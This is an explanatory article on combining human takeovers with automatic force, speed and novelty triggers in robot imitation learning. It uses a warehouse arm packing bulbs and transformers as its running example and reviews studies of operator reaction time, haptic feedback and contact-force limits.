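# Automatic triggers that catch dangers a robot's human operator misses

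## Human takeovers, automatic triggers and why they are combined

To teach a robot a job, engineers record a person doing it with the robot, then train a program, called the policy, to turn the robot's observations into similar actions. The largest policies in use today, vision-language-action models (VLAs), map camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. Policies make mistakes, so a person, called the operator, often watches the robot while it trains or works and can take control or stop it. The operator may stand beside the robot or sit at a screen in another city.

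Operators can respond only to dangers they notice. To catch the others, engineers can add automatic triggers, which are rules or models that stop the robot, slow it down or call the operator.

The running example is a warehouse robot arm that packs glass light bulbs and electrical transformers, which are heavy blocks of iron and copper. Its operator works remotely and follows the arm through two cameras. Jobs of this kind are spreading. The Los Angeles Times reported in *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026) that makers of humanoid robots need remote operators to help machines that get stuck. The operator of the warehouse arm can see where a bulb is and whether the gripper has closed on it, but not how hard the gripper squeezes. A bulb under slightly too much pressure looks the same as one held safely until it breaks.

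### How a robot learns from takeovers

When a policy has only copied recordings, small errors carry the robot into situations that the recordings do not cover, where it makes larger errors. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a method from 2011, addresses this by letting the policy run and asking an expert for the right action in the situations the policy reaches. In the original version, the robot executes either the expert's action or the policy's, chosen at each time step by a weighted coin toss.

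Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, objected that people steer badly when their control comes and goes. They experience it as a lag in the controls and may overcorrect. In the human-gated variant that Kelly and colleagues proposed, the operator decides when to take over and keeps full control until he or she hands it back. The loop runs as follows:

1. The policy drives the robot while the operator watches.
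2. The operator sees the robot heading into trouble and takes control.
3. The operator steers it back to a good state, and the system records what the robot observed and what the operator did.
4. The operator returns control to the policy.
5. After a batch of runs, engineers add the recordings to the training data and train a new version of the policy.

Human takeovers are still current practice. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes their use on a two-armed robot with twenty-joint hands. The operator takes over when they judge that the run "would fail or breach a safety boundary". The robot first returns to a pose from the previous five seconds, so that the correction starts before the error has grown. Three of the five tasks, including uncapping a marker and writing a word, reached 20 successes in 20 trials after the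 takeover stage. A fourth task, turning a marker in the hand, had to skip this stage because the system can rewind the robot's joints but not the marker's position, just as it could not undo a crack in a bulb.

Projects differ in which data they keep from a takeover. The system in *OopsieRecover* (2026) also stores the moments just before it, as evidence of what went wrong. *π\*0.6* (2025) trained a VLA on human corrections, the model's own unassisted runs and reward feedback. Throughput more than doubled on some of the harder tasks, and failures fell by about half.

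The survey *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) points out that a human takeover can prevent a failure and also gives the policy an example at a state where it needs one. When the operator overlooks a hazard, both benefits are lost.

### The human gate

The human gate is the arrangement in which the operator alone decides when to take over. Kelly and colleagues wrote it as a function. Let x be the state of the robot and its surroundings, and let P be the "permitted set", the states that the operator judges to be safe. Then

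g(x) = 1 if x lies outside P, and g(x) = 0 if x lies inside P.

With π_H for the operator's choice of action, π_N for the policy's and o for the policy's observation, the robot executes

g(x) · π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_N(o).

The robot executes the operator's action when g(x) = 1 and the policy's action when g(x) = 0. The observation and the operator's action are added to the training set as a pair only at time steps where g(x) = 1.

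P reflects the operator's judgement, so it may not match the set of states that are actually safe. When the arm grips a bulb too tightly, for example, the operator sees nothing wrong, so the state counts as permitted, g(x) = 0, and the policy keeps control. The original demonstrations may contain some gentle grips, but without a takeover, no recording of a looser grip is added to the training data. Another round of training does not help, because the same person selects the data through the same two cameras.

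A second assumption in the notation is that the operator's action depends on the full state x, while the policy's depends only on an observation o. Kelly and colleagues explain that a human expert has many channels of information that the policy lacks. That is reasonable for a driver sitting in the car, but the remote packing arm can have information its operator lacks, because it has torque sensors in its joints and the operator has only two pictures. The operator will make the same decision in two states that look the same on the screen, even if the arm is about to break glass in one of them.

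Kelly and colleagues note in a footnote that their method relies on the operator for safety during training, so it does not suit domains where the expert "cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations". With the packing arm, nobody can identify the excess grip force from the video, and the operator may react too late to a fast swing. Video delay and human reaction time can easily add up to half a second, in which an arm swinging a transformer at one metre per second travels half a metre.

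Their own experiment lay well inside the limit. A car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, first in simulation and then with a real vehicle among simulated obstacles, with a separate safety driver on watch throughout. On the real vehicle the human-gated policy had no collisions and never left the road. A policy trained on recordings alone collided once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that the vehicle data are too few for firm statistical conclusions. In any case the dangers in this test were ones that a driver could see coming. (They also used the takeovers to set a threshold on the policy's own uncertainty.)

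In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied when people take over from a robot. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, which gave 24 runs and about 200,000 time steps. The researchers then trained a value function, which estimates how well the task is going from a given state. The quality of the robot's momentary action hardly differed between states where people took over and states where they did not, but takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which the estimated value had levelled off or dropped. The value function counted only task success, and nobody could get hurt in the simulation, so the study does not show how people respond to physical danger. The results do suggest that an operator's attention goes to a robot that is visibly getting nowhere. An operator could therefore miss a danger that arises while the robot is making good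 progress, such as an arm crushing a bulb while carrying it quickly to its box.

Some training methods make the problem worse because they also learn from the operator's decision not to intervene. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) reason that a person who chose not to step in found the robot's actions good enough. In their model, operators are likely to take over when their own action would be enough of an improvement on the one they expect from the robot to justify the effort of intervening. For example, if a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter, people will probably intervene if the jar is glass and are less likely to if it is plastic. But if the operator doesn't know that the jar is glass, the training still counts the lack of intervention as approval, so it can reinforce behaviour that caused an unnoticed hazard. Korkmaz and Bıyık scored their robot tasks by success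 rate, which would not reveal this problem.

### Hazard and task failure

A hazard is a state or event that can injure someone or damage the robot or its surroundings. A task failure means the robot does not complete its job. Either can occur without the other.

A robot can create a hazard and still complete its task. *SafeStage* (2026) describes a robot that knocks over a bottle while moving a can to a plate. Because the can arrives, a conventional checker records a success. A task can also fail without a hazard. The packing arm, for example, would fail if it closed its gripper just beside a bulb and came up empty without breaking anything.

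The first kind is common, at least in simulation. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety rules to two existing sets of simulated tasks without changing the tasks. The rules include limits of 200 newtons on contact force, 5 millimetres on how far the robot may shift an object that is not its target, and 15 degrees on the tilt of a carried object. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but each broke a rule in 18–28% of its runs. In kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one rule.

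The simulated scenes contain no people, and a nudge of 6 millimetres counts as a violation, so these figures are not injury rates. They do show, however, that a success rate is a poor guide to hazards. The policy GR00T-N1.7 completed 24.8 percentage points more tabletop tasks than the older OpenVLA-7B, but fewer of its runs were free of violations (72.0% against 77.4%). Similarly, in the benchmark from *OopsieVerse* (2026), which simulates damage to objects, a GR00T model often caused damage in tasks that it completed.

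Anyone choosing a trigger needs to know whether its score measures the risk of task failure or the risk of physical harm. ThriftyDAgger, a well-known method, calls a human when its estimate of risk is high. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Physical AI* that this estimate covers task failure, not physical harm. They therefore treat human takeover as a complement to physical safety mechanisms, not a replacement for them.

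### Automatic triggers and their errors

Most automatic triggers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. If the score rises above the threshold, the trigger fires. Four families cover most of what a builder can choose from:

- **Force, torque and speed limits** fire when a measured physical quantity exceeds a set value.
- **Novelty and uncertainty estimates** fire when the situation is far from the training data or the policy's outputs are unsure.
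- **Safety critics** are learned value functions that estimate the chance of a bad outcome if the robot takes a given action and then follows its policy.
- **Failure predictors** are models that judge from the run so far whether the attempt is failing or will fail.

An automatic gate ("robot-gated" in the literature) starts an intervention on such a trigger alone. In *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, the robot hands over to an expert when the internal features of a VLA deviate too far from those seen in successful demonstrations. The usual motive is to save labour, since a human gate requires somebody to watch the whole time. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) presents its automatic gate mainly as relief from that burden. Catching what a watching person cannot perceive is a different aim,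 and a trigger that saves labour may do it poorly.

A trigger can go wrong in two ways. The table shows them for a force limit on the packing arm.

| | The grip is about to crack the bulb | The robot would have carried on safely and successfully |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger fires** | Catch, if it fires in time | False alarm |
| **Trigger stays silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

The table has no column for the empty grasp. A trigger that fires on an empty grasp may save the operator time, but it prevents no harm, so a team should count such cases separately. The right-hand column is also difficult to assess because nobody sees what would have happened if the trigger had not stopped the arm. Gao and colleagues warn against calling an alarm false merely because no failure followed, since the intervention may have prevented one.

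Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Cai and colleagues show both errors from one trigger in simulated driving, where the robot was to call for help whenever its uncertainty passed a fixed threshold. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the human expert saw a need to step in, but the uncertainty score did not predict the danger. The same trigger also made the robot call for help on a curve that the policy could already handle. No single threshold fixes both errors, because a lower one might have caught the turning car but would have caused more needless calls on curves.

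### The combined gate

In a combined gate, an intervention starts and the robot's policy loses control if the operator takes over (g(x) = 1) or an automatic trigger's score s exceeds its threshold τ.

*BlenDAgger* (2026) describes existing methods as typically either human-gated or robot-gated, but Chernova and Veloso had already combined the two in an algorithm they first published in 2009 and describe in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2014). The robot pauses and requests a demonstration when it is unsure which action to take or when the situation is unlike any it has seen, and the teacher corrects the mistakes it still makes. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) writes the two triggers as a single "or" condition. Chernova and Veloso, who tested the algorithm in simulated driving, argue that the robot and the teacher complement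 each other. The robot is better at finding the states in which it needs help, because it perceives and represents them differently from a person, while the teacher knows the task and can see when an action is wrong.

Because either the operator or the trigger can activate a combined gate, it misses a hazard only if both miss it. However, it adds the trigger's false alarms to the operator's unnecessary takeovers.

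A trigger's overall catch rate is therefore also a poor guide to its worth. Suppose 100 hazards occur and the operator misses 20 of them. A trigger that catches 80 of the 100 might catch all 20 of those misses, or it might catch only the 80 that the operator had already seen and add nothing. The useful measure is the conditional catch rate, the share of the operator's misses that the trigger catches in time. On the packing arm, a camera-based detector of toppled boxes would probably repeat what the operator sees, while a force sensor in the wrist measures forces that the operator can't sense.

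Kelly and colleagues called the 2009 algorithm the closest to their own, but they rejected its requests from the robot. They objected, as they had to the coin toss, that switching control back and forth makes the person steer worse. This is a serious objection to any trigger that hands over control while the arm is moving. It applies much less to a trigger that stops the arm before calling the operator, provided that standing still is safe. An arm holding a transformer, for example, has to keep its grip when it stops.

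A stop protects the bulb but teaches the policy nothing. Wan and colleagues note that under either kind of gate, the corrective actions still come from a person. The operator of the packing arm did not see the excess force before the stop and will not see it afterwards, so the alarm has to include the force reading. Otherwise the operator may see a grip that looks sound, dismiss the alarm and let the arm carry on.

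## Listing the dangers an operator cannot perceive

An alarm can include a force reading only if its designers knew beforehand that the operator lacked information about force. The first step is therefore to list the robot's hazards and why the operator would miss each one, since the reason determines the remedy. For example, a second camera can show the operator a carton that the arm is crushing out of view, but it can't measure grip force.

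For each hazard, a builder can ask five questions:

1. Does any signal of the hazard reach the operator? Contact force, motor heat and the distance to a joint's limit usually don't.
2. If the hazard would show in a picture, does a camera have a clear view of it?
3. Is there time for the operator to notice it, decide and stop the robot over the network?
4. Would this operator recognise it as dangerous?
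5. Will the operator be looking at that moment?

Each "no" is a reason the operator can miss the hazard. There may be several reasons for the same hazard, and the list should record them all, because removing one leaves the others in place.

### No signal reaches the operator

In *RUMI*, Avdiu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested a job very close to the packing arm's. Their operators used a handheld device shaped like a common industrial gripper to pack a light bulb and a much heavier transformer block in simulation. When the simulated gripper touched an object, a small motor locked the device's fingers. The operator felt the resistance, and any further squeeze set the grip force. Operators also packed the objects with the lock switched off, judging the grip by eye. The researchers trained a policy on each set of recordings and counted a bulb as broken if the grip force exceeded 10 newtons.

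| Object and feedback | Operators' mean grip force | Policy's mean grip force | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb, with haptic feedback | 5.66 N | 5.42 N | 94% |
| Bulb, without | 18.46 N | not reported | 0% |
| Transformer, with haptic feedback | 22.82 N | 19.86 N | 97% |
| Transformer, without | 15.83 N | 13.67 N | 99% |

Without touch, the operators gripped the glass bulb harder than the iron transformer, and the policy that learned from them exceeded the breaking force in every run with a bulb. The weaker grip on the transformer did no harm. Part of the difference may come from the controls, because switching off the lock also made operators command finger position instead of force, and a slightly wrong position produces a large force on a hard object.

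The result matters for teams that train on takeovers, because an operator who corrects the arm's aim at a bulb but squeezes too hard adds that dangerous grip to the training data. The policy may not be able to detect the excess force either. In the survey *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models*, Xie and Correll (2025) found that the large general-purpose robot models of the time relied on vision and position control and took no force input.

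Joint limits are also hard to judge by eye. Each joint can turn only so far, and a gripper position that looks easy to reach may need an elbow angle that the arm cannot produce. Avdiu and colleagues asked five people with little experience of remote control to move a box with the handheld device, with no robot present. Each person did this ten times unaided and ten times with a headset that projected a robot arm following their hand. The researchers then checked which movements a real arm could have copied. Joint-position violations occurred in 16 of 50 unaided episodes and 3 of 50 with the projected robot. Joint-speed violations fell from 29 episodes to 11. The projection may not account for all of the improvement, because it came with a routine for lining up the starting pose. The packing arm's operator can see the real arm on video, but the video doesn't show how many more degrees a joint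 can turn.

An operator who cannot feel how hard the robot is pressing can drive a joint to its limit. In *ACE-F* (Yan, Fu and colleagues, 2025), people wiped a simulated table using a control arm that could push back when the robot met resistance. All the demonstrations succeeded with this feedback on, and 76% succeeded with it off. The failures occurred mainly because people pressed until one of the robot's last joints buckled and hit its limit.

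Operators can also receive force information through a display. In *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026) showed readings from the joints and fingertips in the operator's headset and added a vibration at each fingertip on contact. In a gear-assembly task, the operator completed 85 of 100 trials in 75 minutes without the feedback and 93 of 100 in 65 minutes with it. The eight-trial difference could be due to chance, and these figures count completed assemblies, not damage. But Tang and colleagues also report that when operators had only stereo images, objects slipped, the hand gripped too strongly, and parts went in with too much force.

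Motor heat is even harder for the operator to notice. When the robot holds a transformer at arm's length, its shoulder motor draws current and warms up without moving, so the video doesn't change.

### The camera does not show it

Moving a camera or adding another can reveal some hidden hazards, but some contact in a crowded box or on a full shelf will always stay out of view.

In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (Brouwer, Citron and colleagues, 2025), a robot reached into a cabinet shelf among 25 to 28 loose objects and pulled out a red one. The person demonstrating the task saw the view from a camera on the robot's tool and readings from touch sensors on the tool's sides. In one illustrated case, an object outside the camera's view pressed hard against the right side of the tool, and only the force display showed it.

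The researchers then trained policies on 100 demonstrations, with and without the force readings, and ran each policy 40 times. They counted a failed reaction whenever the robot met an excessive force and moved less than half a centimetre in the next 0.8 seconds. The policy without force readings had 412 failed reactions, and the policy with both kinds had 22. These results are for policies, but a person who sees only the same picture also lacks the force readings.

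Sensors have blind areas too. The touch sensors in this experiment covered only the tool, so Brouwer and colleagues also estimated the overall contact force from the torques in the arm's joints. That estimate could detect contacts that the touch sensors missed, but only force changes above about 3.3 newtons were distinguishable from noise, compared with 0.5 newtons for the touch sensors. A builder should list each sensor's blind areas alongside those of each camera.

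Touch can sometimes replace sight. Yan and colleagues put a cardboard screen in front of a box and asked people to place a can in a hole behind the screen. With force feedback, people felt around for the hole and succeeded every time. With Gello, a control device without force feedback, they succeeded half the time. The two devices also differ in how they steer the robot, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

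### It happens too fast

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, described the danger as a race. If a robot arm at distance d moves towards a person at speed v, it arrives after d/v seconds. The person avoids contact only if

T_p + T_d + T_m < d/v,

where T_p is the time to perceive the movement, T_d the time to decide that it is dangerous, and T_m the time to move a hand to the stop button. For a remote operator, the left side also includes the delay of the video, the delay of the stop command and the time the arm needs to brake.

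Helander and colleagues measured how quickly nine men reacted to stop a robot arm when it overshot its target. The men took about 400 milliseconds when the arm moved at 15 centimetres per second and about 250 milliseconds when it moved at 45, because the faster overshoot was easier to notice. The arm still travelled further at the higher speed, 10.9 centimetres compared with 6.

These times are close to a best case, since the men had practised and were waiting for this event. Helander and colleagues also cite an experiment with a surprise, in which people pressed a button to raise a robot and it came towards them instead. The average reaction took 0.53 seconds, and a slow one (two standard deviations above the average) took 1.42 seconds.

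The network can add further delay. *Athena* (2026) describes a rescue robot with a wireless emergency stop. Its builders switched the stop a thousand times in each of five settings, including through a building wall. The delay was normally within the error margin of human reaction time, but at worst it doubled that time. The robot also cuts its own power if no message arrives for 300 milliseconds, a simple automatic trigger for when the operator's stop command can't get through.

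Delay also makes steering worse. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people driving a mobile robot remotely became significantly slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds.

Suppose the packing arm's video and stop command each take 100 milliseconds. A prompt operator then needs 0.45 to 0.6 seconds to send a stop, and a surprised one may need 1.6 seconds, before any braking. Suppose also that the gripper's fingers close at 20 millimetres per second and each millimetre of squeeze adds 10 newtons. The grip force then reaches 10 newtons 0.05 seconds after first contact. Even an operator with a perfect force display would be far too late to prevent this.

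Taking control takes much longer than stopping. In 20 trials in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), operators needed 3 to 10 seconds to go from stopping the robot to steering it with a hand controller. For cars, the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from automation, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

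The hazard list should therefore record whether stopping the robot is enough to prevent each hazard. Stopping is enough when an arm is about to hit a post. But a transformer slipping out of the gripper will fall even if the arm stops, so the robot has to tighten its grip or lower the transformer quickly, and no remote operator can take control in time to do either.

### The operator sees it but does not recognise the danger

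Fast reactions don't help if the operator mistakes a dangerous movement for a safe one. Helander and colleagues treat the chance of injury as the chance of a late response plus the chance of a wrong decision.

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied such decisions in 27 people: 11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and 5 experienced. Each watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by giving it a new point to drive to. Everyone saw the same recorded run, with the same map and camera pictures, until they intervened, so differences in timing came from the people.

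Novices intervened earliest. They reacted to plain signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped, stood close to a wall or returned to a place it had already visited. Intermediate and experienced participants gave the robot more time to recover on its own. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage because they did not realize it would be difficult. In another, the robot turned back into a long tunnel it had already explored, and only a few participants noticed the mistake. Novices' interventions did not significantly increase the area the robot explored compared with leaving it alone. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced group (6.8) and well above the intermediates (4.2).

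The study had only five experienced participants, and just 19 of the 27 participants gave confidence ratings. Its timing analysis also appears to treat each person's four runs as independent, which makes the group differences look more certain than they are. The trouble in the tunnels was lost progress, not injury or damage. For hazards, the novices' habit of stepping in early is an advantage, but their choice of signs is a weakness. An arm that lifts a transformer by one end moves smoothly, without stalling or retracing its path, until the load twists out of the gripper.

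An electrician operating the packing arm might see at once that a transformer's weight sits to one side, while an operator trained on parcels might not. The hazard list should therefore name the operators it was written for, and a team should review it when new staff take over.

### The operator is not looking

According to *Attune* (2026), people who remotely monitor delivery robots and similar machines watch camera feeds for long stretches. Some watch continuously, and others wait for alerts. People are bad at watching continuously. *Underload on the Road*, a study of drivers in partly automated cars, summarises research going back to radar operators in the 1940s. People detect fewer rare events as time passes, with most of the decline in the first 15 minutes before performance levels off. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a 15% drop in detection within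 30 minutes of a monotonous task. Because the decline starts so early, short shifts will not prevent it.

Operators can also become less alert during long quiet periods. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. They had to judge 152 changes in the flight data, each lasting three seconds and following a gap of 8 to 92 seconds. They reacted more slowly after long gaps and gave no answer in about a tenth of the trials. The volunteers were not professional pilots, but the task kept them far busier than supervising a good robot would. As a robot's policy improves, the gaps between interventions grow from seconds to hours, so operators may be less alert when supervising a more reliable packing arm.

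In *A study of human performance* (Beauchamp, 1989), a dissertation on unexpected robot motion, nine people watched a robot while doing another task. The robot travelled further before they stopped it when the other task was more demanding or when the motion began at the edge of their view.

An operator who watches several robots can miss most brief danger signs. Suppose one operator watches four packing arms in turn, two seconds each, and a danger sign stays visible for one second. The operator will glimpse the sign in only three cases out of eight, and some of those glimpses will be too short to help.

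An operator's inattention also affects which triggers are worth having. When the operator is looking at another arm, even a camera-based detector of toppled boxes can catch hazards that no one would notice.

### Giving the operator the signal or stopping the robot

A team could also give the operator the missing signal and leave the decision to them. There is good evidence that this works for contact force. *The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators* (Bergholz, Ferle and Weber, 2023) combined 56 papers on surgical robots with and without haptic feedback. The feedback lowered average forces by 0.83 standard deviations and peak forces by 0.69, both large effects for research on people. In one such experiment, *Impact of a pneumatic surgical robot with haptic feedback function* (Ueda, Miyahara and colleagues, 2023), six people moved grains of puffed rice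 with a surgical robot. Their mean grip force fell from 2.14 to 0.63 newtons when they could feel it.

The form of a signal affects how well an operator can use it. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* reports that surgeons often struggle to relate a force value on a screen to what the tissue undergoes. It also describes an experiment in which a vibration cut the typical maximum force in a drawing exercise from 6.43 to 3.57 newtons. Extra displays also compete for the operator's attention. Tang and colleagues left the wrist-camera pictures out of their operator's headset to avoid clutter.

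Feedback has two advantages over an automatic stop. An operator who can feel the grip records better corrections for the policy to learn from, as the bulb experiment showed. The operator also knows which object the arm is holding, and the safe force depends on the object. A grip of 15 newtons breaks the bulb but is harmless to a transformer, so an automatic stop needs the object identified before it can apply the right limit.

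However, the people in these experiments had their hands on the controls. The force rose only as fast as they squeezed, so they could ease off in time. An operator supervising a policy doesn't control how fast the force rises. The packing arm could send vibrations to the operator's hand during autonomous runs too, but that would save only about 100 milliseconds. *Smart Sensing and Adaptive Reasoning for Enabling Industrial Robots* cites typical reaction times of 250 milliseconds to something seen and 150 to something felt. Both are too slow to save a bulb that breaks within 50 milliseconds.

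An alert is a middle course in which the machine notices the problem and the operator decides what to do. Most participants in the tunnel study, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* by training a robot to call its operator when it was making little progress and a call was likely to help. The learned alerts led to better exploration and fewer unnecessary calls than fixed rules, such as an alert after 12 seconds with almost no movement. But the training rewarded explored area, so a robot trained this way may not alert its operator to a hazard that does not slow it down.

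A team can use both feedback and a trigger. Brouwer and colleagues showed their demonstrators a red warning at 80% of the force limit and ended the demonstration automatically if the contact became excessive. The demonstrators needed about 0.8 seconds to react to a contact, so the warning had to come early, and the automatic stop covered cases where they reacted too slowly.

The remedy for each hazard in the list depends on why the operator misses it. Feedback suits forces that the operator controls during a takeover, and another camera or a contact display suits hidden objects. If the operator has no time to react, only an automatic response will work. If the operator does not recognise the danger, they may not understand a raw signal any better than they understood the picture, so the alert has to name the problem. If the operator's attention has lapsed, the robot should alert them when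 there are seconds to spare and otherwise stop. The bulb needs both haptic feedback for the operator's own corrections and an automatic force limit while the policy is in control.

### The hazard list for the packing arm

In the table below, the time available is the time between when a sensor could first detect the hazard and when harm occurs. The times are estimates for this imaginary arm, with assumptions in brackets, and a builder should replace them with measurements. For comparison, the operator needs roughly 0.5 to 1.6 seconds to send a stop and 3 to 10 seconds to take control.

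| Hazard | Cause of the miss | Sensor that carries the signal | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper squeezes a bulb until it breaks | No signal; too fast | Fingertip force sensor or gripper motor current | 0.05 s (fingers close at 20 mm/s; 10 N per mm) |
| Transformer slides down in a weak grip | No signal; hidden behind the fingers | Fingertip sensor for sideways force | 1 s (20 mm of grip left at 20 mm/s) |
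| Shoulder motor overheats while holding a transformer | No signal | Motor temperature sensor | Several minutes |
| Elbow reaches its limit during a long reach | No signal; too fast | Joint angle sensor | 0.3 s (10° left at 30° per second) |
| Forearm crushes a carton outside both pictures | Hidden from the camera; too fast | Joint torque sensors | 0.2 s (carton gives way after 20 mm at 100 mm/s) |
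| Arm swings a transformer into a post | Too fast | Joint angle sensors and a map of fixed objects | 0.5 s (0.5 m at 1 m/s) |
| Transformer held at one end twists out of the gripper | Visible but not recognised | Wrist force and torque sensor | 2 s (slow lift before the arm speeds up) |
| Loose packing strap catches on the gripper | Visible but not recognised | Existing cameras with a novelty estimate | 5 s (strap visible before the arm lifts) |
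| Stack of boxes leans into the arm's path | Attention on another robot | Existing cameras with a detector | 4 s (stack tips slowly) |
| Worker reaches into the box under the arm | Attention on another robot; too fast | Light curtain or laser scanner | 0.3 s (0.5 m at 1.6 m/s) |

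## Force, torque and speed limits

Four of the ten hazards on the packing arm's list show up first in force or torque readings. A fixed limit on those readings needs no training data, and an engineer can work out from physics when it will trigger.

### Sensing contact

A robot arm can have force sensors in its fingertips and wrist, and torque sensors in its joints. Fingertip sensors measure grip force. A wrist sensor measures external forces on the gripper, such as the weight of a transformer or the pull of a caught strap. It cannot measure grip force, because the two fingers push on an object in opposite directions and their forces cancel at the wrist. Joint torque sensors also respond to contact on the forearm, which a wrist sensor cannot detect.

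Most of the torque in a joint comes from the arm's own weight and motion, so the controller has to separate out the part caused by contact:

1. The sensor in each joint measures the total torque, τ_measured.
2. A model of the arm predicts the torque that the joint needs for its current motion: τ_model = M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) + τ_friction. Here q stands for the joint angles, M for the arm's inertia, C for the effect of moving joints on each other and g for gravity.
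3. The controller subtracts one from the other: τ_external = τ_measured − τ_model.
4. If the external torque in any joint exceeds that joint's threshold, the trigger fires.

Some robots estimate the torque from motor current instead. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the first systems that let people and robots touch worked this way and stopped the robot on contact.

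Suppose the model predicts 30 newton-metres at the shoulder and the sensor reads 38. The extra 8 could come from a push of 10 newtons at the gripper, 0.8 metres away, or from a push of 80 newtons on the upper arm, 0.1 metres away. A torque threshold therefore allows much larger forces near the base of the arm. Readings from the other joints can help locate the push, since a push on the upper arm puts no load on the elbow, but Jiang and Wong note in *A Hierarchical Framework for Robot Safety using Whole-body Tactile Sensors* that joint sensors often can't locate a contact. When the arm is fully stretched, a push straight along it produces almost no torque in any joint.

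Subtracting the torque a model predicts from the measured torque reveals contact accurately only if the model is accurate. A 2-kilogram transformer held 0.8 metres from the shoulder adds about 16 newton-metres of torque at that joint. If the model assumes an empty gripper, the trigger fires as soon as the arm lifts the load. If a team raises the threshold to stop these false alarms, the arm can push a carton with 20 newtons at the gripper before the trigger fires.

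### Stopping, retreating and yielding

The simplest response to contact is to stop the arm. Some systems move it away instead, because an arm that has pinned a carton against a shelf may keep pressing on it after stopping.

Jiang and Wong covered an arm with touch-sensitive skin. When a sensor's reading passes its threshold, the arm retreats in the direction of the push, by a distance proportional to the force. If several sensors fire at once, the hardest contact takes priority. A retreat can cause a second collision, so the system uses a learned model of where contacts occur to slow the arm as it approaches those places. In a demonstration on a remotely controlled arm, a touch from above sent the arm down towards a desk, but the arm stopped before hitting the desk. Jiang and Wong don't report how often the combination of retreating and slowing failed.

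An arm can also yield to excess force while it continues the task. In Yuan, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Force-Modulated Dexterity*, a controller corrects the operator's commands to a robot hand 90 times a second. For a chosen direction, it computes the excess force

e = max(0, f − f_max),

where f is the measured force and f_max the limit. It then shifts the commanded position by a distance ξ that obeys

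m ξ̈ + d ξ̇ + k ξ = e,

so the hand gives way like a damped spring once the force exceeds the limit. (In some tasks the controller leaves out the mass or the spring term.) The limit was 3 newtons for picking up a playing card and 3.5 for cutting paper.

The choice of direction made a large difference. In card picking, the finger yielded only away from the table:

| Controller | Time above the force limit | Cards picked up |
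|---|---|---|
| No yielding | 13.0% | 90.9% |
| Yields in every direction | 7.4% | 37.5% |
| Yields only away from the table | 5.9% | 93.8% |

Force limits sometimes conflict with the task. When the hand turned a nut on a bolt, selective yielding reduced the time above the force limit only from 27.4% to 23.3%. Yielding in every direction reduced it to 8.0%, but the hand completed fewer turns.

Yuan and colleagues also tested such a controller with learned policies. One policy learned from the operators' uncorrected commands, and the controller corrected its movements only at run time. This policy failed to lift the card in all 18 trials. A policy that learned from the corrected movements did better. If a force limit changes how the arm moves, the policy should therefore train on the movements the arm actually made.

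### The contact-speed rule

A force trigger cannot prevent the initial impact, because the force in a collision peaks within milliseconds. To limit that peak, the arm must already be moving slowly enough when it touches someone.

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives a rule for this speed for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the main safety standard for robot installations, adopted the specification's contact limits unchanged in its Annex M. The revision no longer classifies a robot by itself as collaborative. A builder has to show that the whole application is safe, which for the packing arm includes the gripper and whatever it holds.

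The rule treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. A robot of effective mass m_R moves at speed v towards a body part of mass m_H, and the flesh is a spring of stiffness k. The spring is at its tightest when both masses move at the same speed. By then it has absorbed the energy ½μv², where μ is the "reduced mass":

μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).

A spring under force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit F:

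v = F / √(μk).

For a hand, the specification uses a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre (Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues, *ISO/TS 15066*, 2022). The force limit is 280 newtons in the first half-second and 140 newtons after that (*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, 2022). The limits are based largely on a study of the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain, so they mark the onset of pain rather than injury.

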